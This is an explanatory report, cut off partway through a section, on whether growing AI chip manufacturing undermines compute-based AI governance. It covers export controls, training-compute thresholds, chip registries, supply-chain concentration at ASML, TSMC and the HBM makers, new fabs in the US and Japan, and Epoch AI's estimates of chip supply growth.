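# Whether expanding chip manufacturing capacity undermines compute-based AI governance

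## What is compute-based AI governance, and what does it rely on?

Compute-based AI governance is the attempt to steer AI development by controlling the computing power (compute) behind it. The United States already restricts which chips companies may sell to China, and the European Union places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train. Some proposals go much further, up to an international ban on the largest training runs. All of these approaches rely on the assumption that compute is the one ingredient of advanced AI that officials can find, count and withhold.

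The compute comes from AI chips, which are processors for AI work in data centers. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100, and Google's TPUs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the fullest early case for governing AI through compute, estimates that in 2022 high-end AI chips made up less than 1% of all advanced chips and roughly one in 400,000 chips of any kind. So a rule about AI chips need not affect phones, laptops or games consoles.

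Developers use these chips for training and inference. Training creates a model by processing an enormous amount of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question in a chatbot. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model, meaning one among the most capable of its time, takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes only a few. In total, though, inference uses more of the world's AI compute than training does, because so many people use the models.

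Most proposals aim at training because a frontier training run needs a great many chips working together, usually in a building that is hard to hide. Once trained, a model is a file, about a terabyte for the largest open ones, and anyone with a copy can run it on a small cluster. To police inference, a government would have to watch small clusters as well as giant ones, which Barnett thinks could be prohibitively difficult.

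### Four properties

AI needs compute, data, algorithms, and people with the skill to combine them. Regulators could in principle target any of these, but data and algorithms are hard to restrict because they are easy to copy. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Compute is physical, and it has also mattered a great deal to AI development. The amount used to train notable AI systems grew about 350 million-fold in the thirteen years before 2024. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute governable.

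Large concentrations of compute are detectable. A supercomputer with 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, which is as much as a town uses. Such a site also needs permits, a grid connection and a very large building. However, finding the building doesn't reveal what the chips inside are doing, and most large data centers hold ordinary servers.

Unlike a published algorithm, compute is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can unplug it or refuse to rent it out, and while one customer is using its capacity, nobody else can.

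Compute can be measured. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second, and a training run might achieve 30% of that in practice. At that rate, a cluster of 20,000 H100s would need about 195 days to perform 10^26 operations, the level that triggered a US reporting rule in 2023. An official who knows how many chips someone owns can therefore estimate which training runs the owner is able to attempt, which nobody can do from a count of researchers.

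The supply of compute is concentrated. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Some steps in making AI chips have between one and three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 for each of the sensitive dual-use products that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge.

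Concentration, unlike the other properties, depends on the current state of the industry. A chip will always be a physical object that draws power and performs a measurable number of operations, but the number of companies able to make one can change. Concentration also supports the other properties, because chips are far easier to detect, count and withhold when they all come from a few factories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) goes further and treats hardware-level governance as a whole as dependent on concentrated manufacturing, which China is spending heavily to escape.

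*The LLM Mirage* (2026), a critique of compute-centered policy, attributes compute's appeal largely to institutional convenience: export-control agencies already write thresholds, license shipments and audit infrastructure, so regulating chips suits their existing procedures. Several of the 2024 paper's nineteen authors also worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how governments regulate AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, called suspicion about this healthy. Neither point shows that compute lacks the four properties, but both are reasons to check how much each governance tool depends on them.

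### The tools

Export controls restrict who may buy chips or the machines for making them. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most capable AI chips to Chinese organizations, and it tightened the rules a year later. In January 2026 it loosened them with a rule that, according to the Institute for Progress, another think tank, permits case-by-case exports of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the best. The rule also caps export volume, and CNAS (2026) estimated that the cap could be 850,000 H200s. Beijing objected, and by mid-May, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*, Chinese companies had bought none. Performance limits and volume caps both rely on compute being quantifiable. But export controls depend most on excludability and concentrated supply, because refusing to sell hurts only a buyer who cannot get something as good from another seller.

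Reporting and licensing rules apply to developers whose training compute exceeds a threshold, measured in operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A US rule required developers to notify the government above 10^26 operations, until the executive order behind it was revoked in January 2025. A licensing rule would require developers to get permission first. Thresholds only work if compute can be quantified, and regulators must also be able to detect it if they hope to catch developers who don't report. At present, regulators mostly rely on the developers' own figures, and Ansari found no independent technical check on them in the EU, the US or the UK. Thresholds depend little on concentrated supply, at least directly, because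 an operation counts the same whoever made the chip.

A chip registry tracks each AI chip from the factory through every later sale. Officials must be able to count the chips and, at least during an audit, find them. Production must also be concentrated in a few places, because the registry will be incomplete if chips aren't recorded when they are made. Sastry and colleagues think that, with only a handful of fabs (chip factories) in the world, it would be hard for anyone to build one in secret and make unregistered "ghost chips" close to the state of the art.

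Hardware-enabled mechanisms are chip features that verify or limit the chip's use. A chip might report its location, count its own operations, or stop working when a license expires. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) explains that the Chip Security Act, which was before the US Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorized locations. These features extend excludability beyond the point of sale, and those that meter computation also rely on compute being quantifiable. Their weakness is again that they depend on concentrated production, because a government can require features only from chipmakers within its reach. Many are also far from ready. Ansari rates on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as still needing research and development.

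International limits on training are the most demanding tool. In the version Barnett outlines, states prohibit training above a compute threshold and move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers. They track production so that new chips go only to those sites, and they restrict research that would make the threshold easier to evade. Each state must also be able to check that its rivals are complying. This requires all four properties at once, because inspectors have to find the clusters, measure what they do, withhold chips from everyone outside the system, and monitor every chip factory.

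### Three kinds of expansion

The chip industry is growing quickly. "Expansion" can mean three different changes, which damage different tools of compute-based governance.

Suppose the same companies produce more chips, with TSMC building new fabs, ASML supplying the machines, and ten times as many AI chips going to the same customers. Washington can still refuse export licenses, but the same error rate now means more missing chips. If 1% of a million chips go missing, that is 10,000 chips, the low end of Barnett's range for training a frontier model. If 1% of ten million go missing, that is 100,000, the high end. A registry that is just as accurate in percentage terms would therefore miss enough chips for a secret project ten times as large. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* attributes continued smuggling mainly to enforcers' inability to track AI chips effectively at scale, even at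 current volumes. More chips also means more developers can afford to cross a fixed training threshold, so a rule written for a few companies may come to cover many.

If world output stayed flat but a country outside the American alliance learned to make competitive chips, the registry would have no more chips to track than before, and the EU's threshold would work as it did. Export controls would weaken, however, because buyers turned away by the United States could buy elsewhere. Mandatory chip features would also weaken, since customers who dislike being monitored could choose chips without them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns, more mildly, that chip-level controls could let foreign suppliers present themselves as the neutral option.

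How much a new chipmaker matters depends on whether it can make good chips in very large numbers. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that quality or quantity alone is not enough. Controls may help create such chipmakers. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, favors a non-proliferation regime for advanced chips but acknowledges that it would encourage smuggling and domestic supply chains.

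In the remaining case, the makers and the number of chips stay the same, but ownership spreads from a few big cloud providers to hundreds of companies and dozens of governments. The seller's government keeps all its power over future shipments but has difficulty controlling chips that have already been sold. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* points out that American companies have no control over what customers do with GPUs after selling them. An international limit on training is weakened most, because inspectors have more sites to check and more governments must agree, any one of which may refuse. Barnett considers it much easier to track new production than to find chips that have already been sold and distributed, and fears that wide proliferation might be effectively irreversible.

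Real events mix these cases. A new Chinese fab adds chips and strengthens a rival maker, and its chips will probably go to owners whom American officials cannot inspect. A large sale to a Gulf state only adds a holder. Evidence about one kind of expansion is therefore weak evidence about another.

### Where leverage comes from

One view is that control over chips gives less leverage when chips are abundant. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI chips are a form of capital, that capital moves to wherever it earns the most, and that a ban works like a large tax, which slows this movement but cannot stop it. CNAS wrote in May 2026 that the current shortage gives the United States "greater leverage", since every chip that goes to China is one that an American company cannot have. TSMC's chief executive doesn't expect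 supply to catch up with demand until 2027. If some of the leverage comes from the shortage, that part should fade when the shortage ends, though CNAS doesn't draw this conclusion.

The opposing view is that leverage comes from concentration in the supply chain, which can persist however much production grows. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of market concentration along the AI supply chain, states the principle that whoever controls an input nobody else can supply controls everything that requires it. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call a state's use of such a position the "chokepoint effect". The argument is the same whether one million or ten million chips a year depend on that input.

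Commenters on the forum post made the same case. One, who works on chip export policy, argued that controls don't need to stop every chip, and that a ten-to-one American advantage in compute over China would be worth having even if some chips got through. Another noted that the oil industry has no equivalent of ASML's monopoly on EUV machines. The post's author conceded that export controls probably matter, but still doubted that policy on where chips are made does.

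Some of this disagreement is about what the leverage is for. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) distinguishes relative from absolute capability. If governments mainly care about the most capable models of the day, cheaper compute does limited harm to compute governance, because those models will come from the few developers with the most chips as long as scaling keeps improving models. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) relies on this reasoning. It argues that the best-equipped developers can use their stronger models to defend against everyone else's, so governing the moving frontier is likely to be enough. Barnett is concerned with an absolute level of capability, at which a model could cause a catastrophe or help build one that could. That level stays the same as the leading developers advance,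 and each year's additional chips allow more people to reach it.

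## Who makes AI chips, and will new factories spread production out?

New factories could change only one property of compute, its concentrated supply. Whether they do depends on which step of production they duplicate. An AI chip passes through companies in at least five countries, and a chokepoint at one step can hold up production however many suppliers the other steps have.

### From design to server

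Nvidia supplies about 86% of AI chips, according to Akimitsu, but owns no chip factories. It designs its chips and pays TSMC to make them. AMD and Google do the same, and the American company Broadcom helps design Google's TPUs. Engineers lay out a chip's billions of transistors with specialized software, most of it from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA.

A fab then builds the design in layers on a silicon wafer. For the finest layers, an EUV machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating. Other machines etch the pattern into the wafer, deposit thin films and check for defects, and the fab repeats this cycle many times. ASML's machines are therefore only part of what a fab needs. In an announcement about its Arizona site, TSMC also listed tools from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the Dutch company ASM and Japan's Tokyo Electron. The finished wafer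 holds dozens of logic dies, the rectangles of silicon that do an AI chip's calculations.

Memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor, in their own fabs. More than 20 significant companies made computer memory in the 1990s. Repeated booms and busts bankrupted most of them, and CNAS counts three main companies today: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

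Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and the HBM into one AI chip. In CoWoS, TSMC's main method, the parts sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer whose dense wiring carries data quickly between them. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then build the chips into servers at plants in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and elsewhere.

The shares and index values below are those that Akimitsu compiled as of July 2026.

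| Step | Main suppliers | Leading share | Herfindahl index | Most direct legal reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google with Broadcom | 86% (Nvidia) | – | United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | United States |
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | about 10,000 | Netherlands |
| Leading-edge logic wafers | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | 92% (Taiwan) | – | Taiwan |
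| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 57% (SK Hynix) | 4,174 | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Intel | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | – | – | Taiwan and the plants' host countries |

Akimitsu's source for Taiwan's 92% share dates from 2021, before factories in Arizona made any of these chips, so the share is probably a little lower now.

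The last column lists governments with authority over a supplier's headquarters or factories. The United States also claims authority over certain goods made abroad. Its foreign direct product rule requires an American export license for them if American technology or equipment helped to make them. TSMC's fabs use many American tools, so the United States can claim authority over chips that never enter the country. In December 2024 it used the same reasoning to restrict sales of South Korean HBM to China. Among US allies, the Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping any EUV machine to China, and Japan has required export licenses for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since 2023.

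### How concentrated is each step?

The Herfindahl index compares concentration across very different markets. It is the sum of the squares of each supplier's market share in percent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal suppliers score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. American antitrust agencies treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

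Akimitsu's figure for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is 4,174, the sum of the squared market shares of 57%, 22% and 21% (3,249 + 484 + 441). That is as concentrated as a market with 2.4 equal suppliers. Design software, at 2,030, is as concentrated as a market with about five equal suppliers. In packaging, TSMC's 90% share alone gives 8,100. Akimitsu leaves out the small suppliers that share the remaining 10%, but they could add at most 100 points.

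TSMC will probably still dominate packaging next year. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese electronics industry publication, forecasts in *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) that 26 million high-end AI chips for cloud data centers will ship in 2027 and that TSMC will package 85.8% of them. That share alone contributes about 7,360 to the concentration index. This figure isn't comparable with the 8,100 for 2025, which is based on TSMC's 90% share of CoWoS-type packaging for all products, while the 85.8% is its predicted share of high-end cloud AI chips across all packaging methods. An index of 7,360 is equivalent to about 1.4 equal suppliers. TSMC's share would have to fall to 42% before it stopped pushing the index above 1,800 by itself.

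Packaging capacity looks more spread out than this. *Tech Forum 2025*, a DIGITIMES release from September 2025, projected that companies other than TSMC would hold 31% of CoWoS-class capacity by the end of 2026, up from 26% two years earlier. It concluded that high-end AI chips would no longer depend overwhelmingly on TSMC's packaging lines, which is hard to reconcile with DIGITIMES's newer forecast of 85.8%. Part of the explanation may be that the other companies are packaging server CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside AI chips. DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* reported in November 2026 that TSMC gives AI chips priority on its CoWoS lines, so CPU orders are going to Taiwan's ASE and its subsidiary SPIL and to the American company Amkor.

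### New fabs

TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, where the company plans to invest $265 billion, is the largest of the new projects outside Taiwan and China. TSMC lists six fabs for logic wafers, two packaging plants and a research center, and intends to build several more plants. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) puts the eventual total at 12 fabs and packaging plants.

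So far, one of these fabs is making chips. It has run at high volume since late 2024 on N4, a process of the 4-nanometer (nm) generation. Smaller numbers in these names indicate newer generations of technology, not the size of any particular part of the chip. According to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), TSMC aims to start volume production of 3 nm chips at the second fab in the second half of 2027, and of 2 nm and A16 chips, a generation further on, at the third by the end of the decade. The second fab's building was complete in 2025, but Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that equipment would start moving into it in the last quarter of 2026, and into the third fab in September 2027. TSMC had begun preparing the fourth fab's site by July, and it broke ground on the fifth on December 4, 2026, without giving a production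 date.

Not all of this capacity is for AI. Apple says the first fab is making more than 100 million chips in 2026 for Apple products, including iPhones, iPads and watches.

TSMC's expansion in Arizona spreads chip production across countries but not across companies. Suppose TSMC made 90% of the world's most advanced chips and moved a third of that production to Arizona. Measured by company, TSMC's share would still give a concentration index of 8,100 (90²). Measured by country, Taiwan's 60% and the United States' 30% would give 4,500 (60² + 30²). Buyers would be better protected against an earthquake or a blockade, but they would have no more alternatives to TSMC. The shift may also be slower than the Arizona announcements suggest, because TSMC is still expanding in Taiwan. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) gives the first half of 2028 as the start date for a new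 fab in the south of the island.

Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, could do more to spread production, since it belongs to a different company. It will use a 2 nm process, and its main customer is Tesla, under a $16.5 billion contract. Accounts of its progress conflict. *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026) reported in September that production had begun. Two months later, *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (Free Press Journal, 2026) put trial operations in December and mass production in 2027. The September report may have been referring to early test wafers, and 2027 is the safer date for planning. The town's mayor says Samsung has also laid most of the foundations for a second fab at Taylor (Farooqui, 2026, *Samsung racing ahead to complete work on its second Texas chip factory*).

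Samsung's Taylor fab may do little for data centers at first. Tesla's AI5, which is due to be made there, is a chip for self-driving systems (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*). Orders from Broadcom would matter more for data centers because Broadcom works on Google's TPUs. Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, treats such orders as possible but undecided, and argues that Samsung's chance of catching up with TSMC depends on stable output and a competitive yield, which is the share of chips that work.

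Intel and Rapidus are further behind as suppliers to other companies. Intel opened a fab in Chandler, Arizona, in October 2025 for its 18A process, a rival to TSMC's 2 nm, but built it primarily for its own processors. Rapidus, a young company backed heavily by the Japanese government, made its first 2 nm test transistors at Chitose, in northern Japan, in July 2025. It is aiming for mass production in 2027 but has never mass-produced a chip. Elon Musk also wants to build fabs, which CNAS called an "ambitious goal" in May 2026. CNAS notes that a new fab takes two to four years to construct, and sometimes longer, so Musk's fabs could not add capacity before 2028.

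If Samsung, Intel or Rapidus succeeded, Nvidia would have a real alternative to TSMC, and the chokepoint in wafer fabrication would weaken. But all three need ASML's EUV machines, and they buy the rest of their equipment from much the same American, Dutch and Japanese companies as TSMC. A second successful chipmaker would therefore move the chokepoint from fabrication to equipment, and governments could still keep a country from making advanced chips by withholding the machines.

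### New packaging plants

Packaging is the step where a rival to TSMC has made the most progress. Intel's method, EMIB, places small silicon bridges in the base under the chip only where neighboring dies need to connect, so it doesn't need the full-size interposer used in TSMC's CoWoS. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, expects EMIB to cost less than CoWoS if yields are similar, though nobody has yet fully validated EMIB's performance and reliability at scale.

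Large customers are adopting EMIB anyway. DIGITIMES's *Google、聯發科擁抱「先進封裝多元化」 英特爾、台積電再交鋒* (2026) reports that Google will use it for a TPU and that many Taiwanese suppliers privately see a need for more than one source of packaging. On November 18, 2026, Microsoft became the first company to say publicly that it would use EMIB, for the chips it designs for its Azure cloud service, according to DIGITIMES's *ASIC陣營加速擴大封裝來源 Google、微軟接力搶英特爾EMIB* (2026). Intel is preparing a newer version, EMIB-T, for high-volume production in 2027. One early user, the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek, describes its EMIB yields as very good and plans to start volume production of its second AI chip in 2028, according to DIGITIMES's *英特爾EMIB良率達標 聯發科第2代ASIC產品2028準時量產* (2026).

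Intel is American, but some of this work seems to happen in Malaysia. TrendForce reported in August that about $1.3 billion of HBM had gone to Malaysia, while shipments to Taiwan had fallen below $3 billion. Analysts think only Intel could be attaching HBM to chips there at scale. The evidence is circumstantial, but if they are right, a step that governments used to associate almost entirely with Taiwan now happens in Malaysia too.

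Intel's EMIB technology could remove much of the packaging chokepoint while leaving the one in wafer fabrication. Intel can package dies that TSMC made, and TrendForce suggests that TSMC's wafer business could benefit, presumably because more packaging capacity lets TSMC sell more wafers.

Arizona has the opposite problem. It has a working fab but no advanced packaging plant. TSMC aims to offer CoWoS there before 2029, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Amkor started building a packaging campus in nearby Peoria in October 2025 and has said production will begin in early 2028. Until then, most AI dies from Phoenix will have to go to Asia for packaging, usually to Taiwan, so a blockade of the island would also hold up American-made chips. Both plants would bring packaging to the United States, but only Amkor's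 would add a competitor to TSMC. Neither will soon match the scale of Taiwan, where Qin and Yang (2026), in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*, describe the small city of Taibao becoming one of the world's largest packaging bases.

### Who gains leverage when production moves?

Fabs in Arizona mainly give the United States a more secure supply of chips. They do less to extend its power over exports, because it already regulates Nvidia directly and already claims authority over TSMC's chips through the foreign direct product rule. But they do make enforcement easier. American officials could inspect a fab in Phoenix, order it to record every AI die for a registry, or direct its output in an emergency, all without asking the government in Taipei.

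Taiwan stands to lose part of its "silicon shield", the protection it is thought to get from the world's need for its chips, which discourages China from attacking and gives other countries a reason to defend the island. The loss will be gradual, because TSMC introduces new processes in Taiwan first. It began volume production of 3 nm chips there at the end of 2022, almost five years ahead of the target for Arizona. It plans to start volume production of A14, the generation that follows 2 nm and A16, in 2028, but has set no date for making it in Arizona. If the United States were cut off from Taiwan, it would therefore still have advanced chips, but not the most advanced ones.

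American policy goes beyond fabs. Under a January 2026 trade deal, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion directly in the United States, and the Department of Commerce says a further $250 billion is intended to bring over other critical parts of the supply chain. Moving those parts would affect Taiwan's position more than another fab would, because Arizona's fabs will depend on Taiwan for as long as they are missing.

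The Netherlands loses no influence when TSMC builds a fab in Phoenix instead of Tainan, because TSMC needs ASML's machines in either place. New chipmakers such as Rapidus give ASML more customers and, if anything, increase the Dutch government's influence. Japan is in a similar position through Tokyo Electron and Japanese silicon wafer makers, and would gain a leading-edge chipmaker of its own if Rapidus succeeded. South Korea keeps its leverage over memory because SK Hynix and Samsung together hold nearly four-fifths of the HBM market, and a logic die made in Arizona is of little use for AI without HBM. However, Samsung's fab in Texas puts some Korean-owned production under American jurisdiction.

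Leverage over wafers is thus moving slowly from Taiwan to the United States. The other three governments are keeping most of their leverage, so the United States will still need their cooperation after the Arizona fabs open. CNAS sees a vital role in that cooperation for Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to coordinate chip supply chains among allies.

### Do resilience and control pull against each other?

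A supply chain needs several independent suppliers if it is to survive any single accident, war or refusal to supply. But a government can cut other countries off only if they have no independent supplier to turn to, so governments seem unable to have both a resilient supply chain and control over it.

Adding suppliers in Malaysia or Japan for a single production step makes supply safer, but it also adds governments whose consent an export ban requires. If companies in three allied countries can all package AI chips, a ban fails if any one of the three governments refuses to join. If each has a 90% chance of cooperating, independently of the others, all three will cooperate only about 73% of the time (0.9³).

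Supply resilience and American control don't conflict when an adversary holds the chokepoint. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, which Akimitsu counts among the inputs to AI hardware, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. A second source would make American supply more resilient without reducing American control, because China held that control. Akimitsu argues that a second source is feasible because production is concentrated where countries built refineries, and bauxite and zinc processing outside China could yield far more gallium than it does now.

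Allies can have fabs in Phoenix, Taylor and Chitose while ASML remains the only maker of EUV machines. They could then withstand the loss of one fab, and a country outside the alliance would still struggle to build a competitive fab of its own. A disaster at ASML would delay new fabs everywhere, but existing fabs could keep making chips with the machines they have.

The control ASML provides is limited because it takes effect slowly. Refusing to sell someone a finished chip takes effect at once, but refusing to sell a lithography machine mostly affects the chips its buyer hoped to make years later. If a country that already had EUV machines began selling AI chips to a banned customer, the Netherlands could withhold new machines and ASML could stop servicing the old ones, but production wouldn't stop immediately. Building more fabs in allied countries therefore does little to weaken governments'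 control over who can make advanced chips in the 2030s. It does more to weaken their control over who can buy advanced chips next month, unless every country with a fab enforces the same rules.

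## How fast is the supply of AI chips growing, and what limits it?

So far, the expansion has mostly meant more chips from the same makers. The best public figures come from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release and when Nvidia's H100 was new to the market, it grew roughly sixfold.

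The installed stock has grown at a similar rate, increasing by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. About 62% of the world's AI compute was therefore less than a year old (1 − 1/2.6). If growth continued at this rate, a rule that applied only to newly made chips would cover most AI compute within about a year.

### How Epoch makes its estimates

Chip companies seldom publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch estimates the number from revenue. For Nvidia, it uses the company's comments to investors to split reported revenue among chip models, then divides each model's revenue by its estimated price. It converts the chip counts into H100-equivalents by comparing the peak number of 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second. Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

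According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the estimates could be about 1.5 times too high or too low. Epoch is most confident in its Nvidia figures, because Nvidia has disclosed some shipment totals, and least confident in Amazon's. Epoch also leaves out smaller chip designers, ignores retired chips, and counts chips on delivery, though some don't yet have a data center to run in. These problems affect the total more than the growth rate, because an error of the same proportion in every quarter doesn't change how fast the total grows.

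In January 2026, Epoch AI published a higher figure of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The figures differ mainly because they cover different periods. Epoch fitted a single exponential trend to every quarter since 2022, so the surge of 2023 raised the average. One year of sixfold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth multiply compute by 37.5, which averages about 3.3 times a year, although compute didn't grow at that rate in any of the three years. The newer figure of 2.5 is a better guide to the future. The choice matters for planning because, over five years, growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies compute by about 390, while growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies it by about 100.

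The surge also looks exceptional compared with earlier years. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total compute of Nvidia's chips had grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019. Some signs suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

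### More wafers, a larger share or better chips?

Chipmakers can add compute by processing more wafers, giving AI a larger share of the wafers they already process, or getting more compute out of each wafer. Epoch's January data show roughly how much of Nvidia's growth came from selling more chips and how much from selling more powerful ones. Excluding the H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, Nvidia sold about 790,000 AI chips in the third quarter of 2024 and just over a million a year later. The number of chips rose by only 28%, but their combined compute tripled.

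Most of that gain came from using more silicon rather than better silicon. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, each contain two large dies, while an H100 contains one of about the same size. The number of dies Nvidia sold grew by a factor of 2.4, while the compute per die grew by a factor of only about 1.25 (2.4 × 1.25 = 3).

New fabs probably supplied little of the extra silicon. TSMC told investors in October 2026 that its total capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). That total includes older processes, and advanced capacity may have grown faster, but hardly fast enough to explain a 2.4-fold increase. AI companies mostly took a larger share of existing production by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs. They had plenty of room to do so, since Epoch AI estimates that the four largest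 designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025.

Growth from AI's rising share of advanced wafers will run out. If AI's use of these wafers kept growing 2.4 times a year while total supply grew by 10% a year, AI's share would rise from 12% to 26% after one year and 57% after two. In the third year, AI would need more wafers than the industry could make. After that, AI compute could grow only as fast as new fabs and better chips allowed, or about 1.4 times a year on these numbers (1.1 from more wafers × 1.25 from better chips). TSMC could delay this point by building advanced capacity faster, and it now plans to make most of its new capacity advanced. But phone makers will want to keep some wafers, which would bring that point closer.

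Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that AI has already reached this point in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, so he thinks AI can't take any more capacity from phones and PCs. If his claim covers all advanced wafers, it is hard to reconcile with Epoch's 12%. It is more convincing for TSMC's 3 nm process, which is used to make Nvidia's Rubin and Google's TPU v7. The interviewer cited SemiAnalysis's forecast that Nvidia alone would have around 70% of 3 nm capacity by 2027. Spare capacity on an older process is little help to a company whose chip is designed for 3 nm.

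AI companies have even less room to expand their share of packaging and HBM, because the same four designers already used over 90% of both in 2025. Memory makers can convert standard memory (DRAM) lines to HBM, but CNAS reports that a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of standard DRAM. It also reports that AI already accounts for most DRAM demand. Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025, and analysts expect the resulting shortages to shrink the PC market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026.

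### How the bottleneck moved

Packaging was the tightest limit on AI chip production in 2023. TSMC had little capacity for CoWoS, its advanced packaging process, because few products had needed it before. By Epoch's figures, capacity was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. TSMC could expand this quickly because packaging is a much simpler process than making the dies.

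CNAS names electric power for data centers as the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging was still the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took over later in 2025. These accounts are compatible because Epoch covers only the components of a chip, while a power shortage limits how many finished chips a company can run. CNAS adds that the two kinds of constraint interact, because a company that expects to be short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand.

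By 2026 the tightest constraint was the supply of chips, particularly logic wafers and memory. Data centers had become comparatively easy to add. Patel says they take less than a year to build, and that Amazon has finished some in eight months. TSMC's 3 nm lines went from around 70% of capacity in early 2025 to near or above 100% by the end of that year, partly because TSMC postponed maintenance. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could produce.

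The shortage affected even the largest customers. Patel says that when Google asked TSMC for more capacity in late 2025, TSMC could offer only 5–10% more for 2026. Some companies also still lacked packaging capacity. CNAS notes that a shortage of CoWoS packaging reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 AI chip production from four million to three million. Some of SK Hynix's customers have reportedly offered to pay for its new production lines, including the EUV machines.

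Rental prices for old chips are further evidence of scarcity. Patel estimates that an H100, which Nvidia began selling in 2022, costs its owner about $1.40 an hour over five years, including the data center. Some AI developers have signed contracts of two to three years to rent H100s at $2.40 an hour. The rent on an old chip normally falls as better ones arrive, but buyers who cannot get enough new chips will keep paying for old ones.

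### Why chipmakers didn't build sooner

A chipmaker must commit to a new fab years before it can sell chips made there. Epoch AI estimates that a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years, including two to four years of construction as well as permits and other preparation. A major upgrade of an existing fab takes about two years. Equipment delivery alone takes 12 to 18 months.

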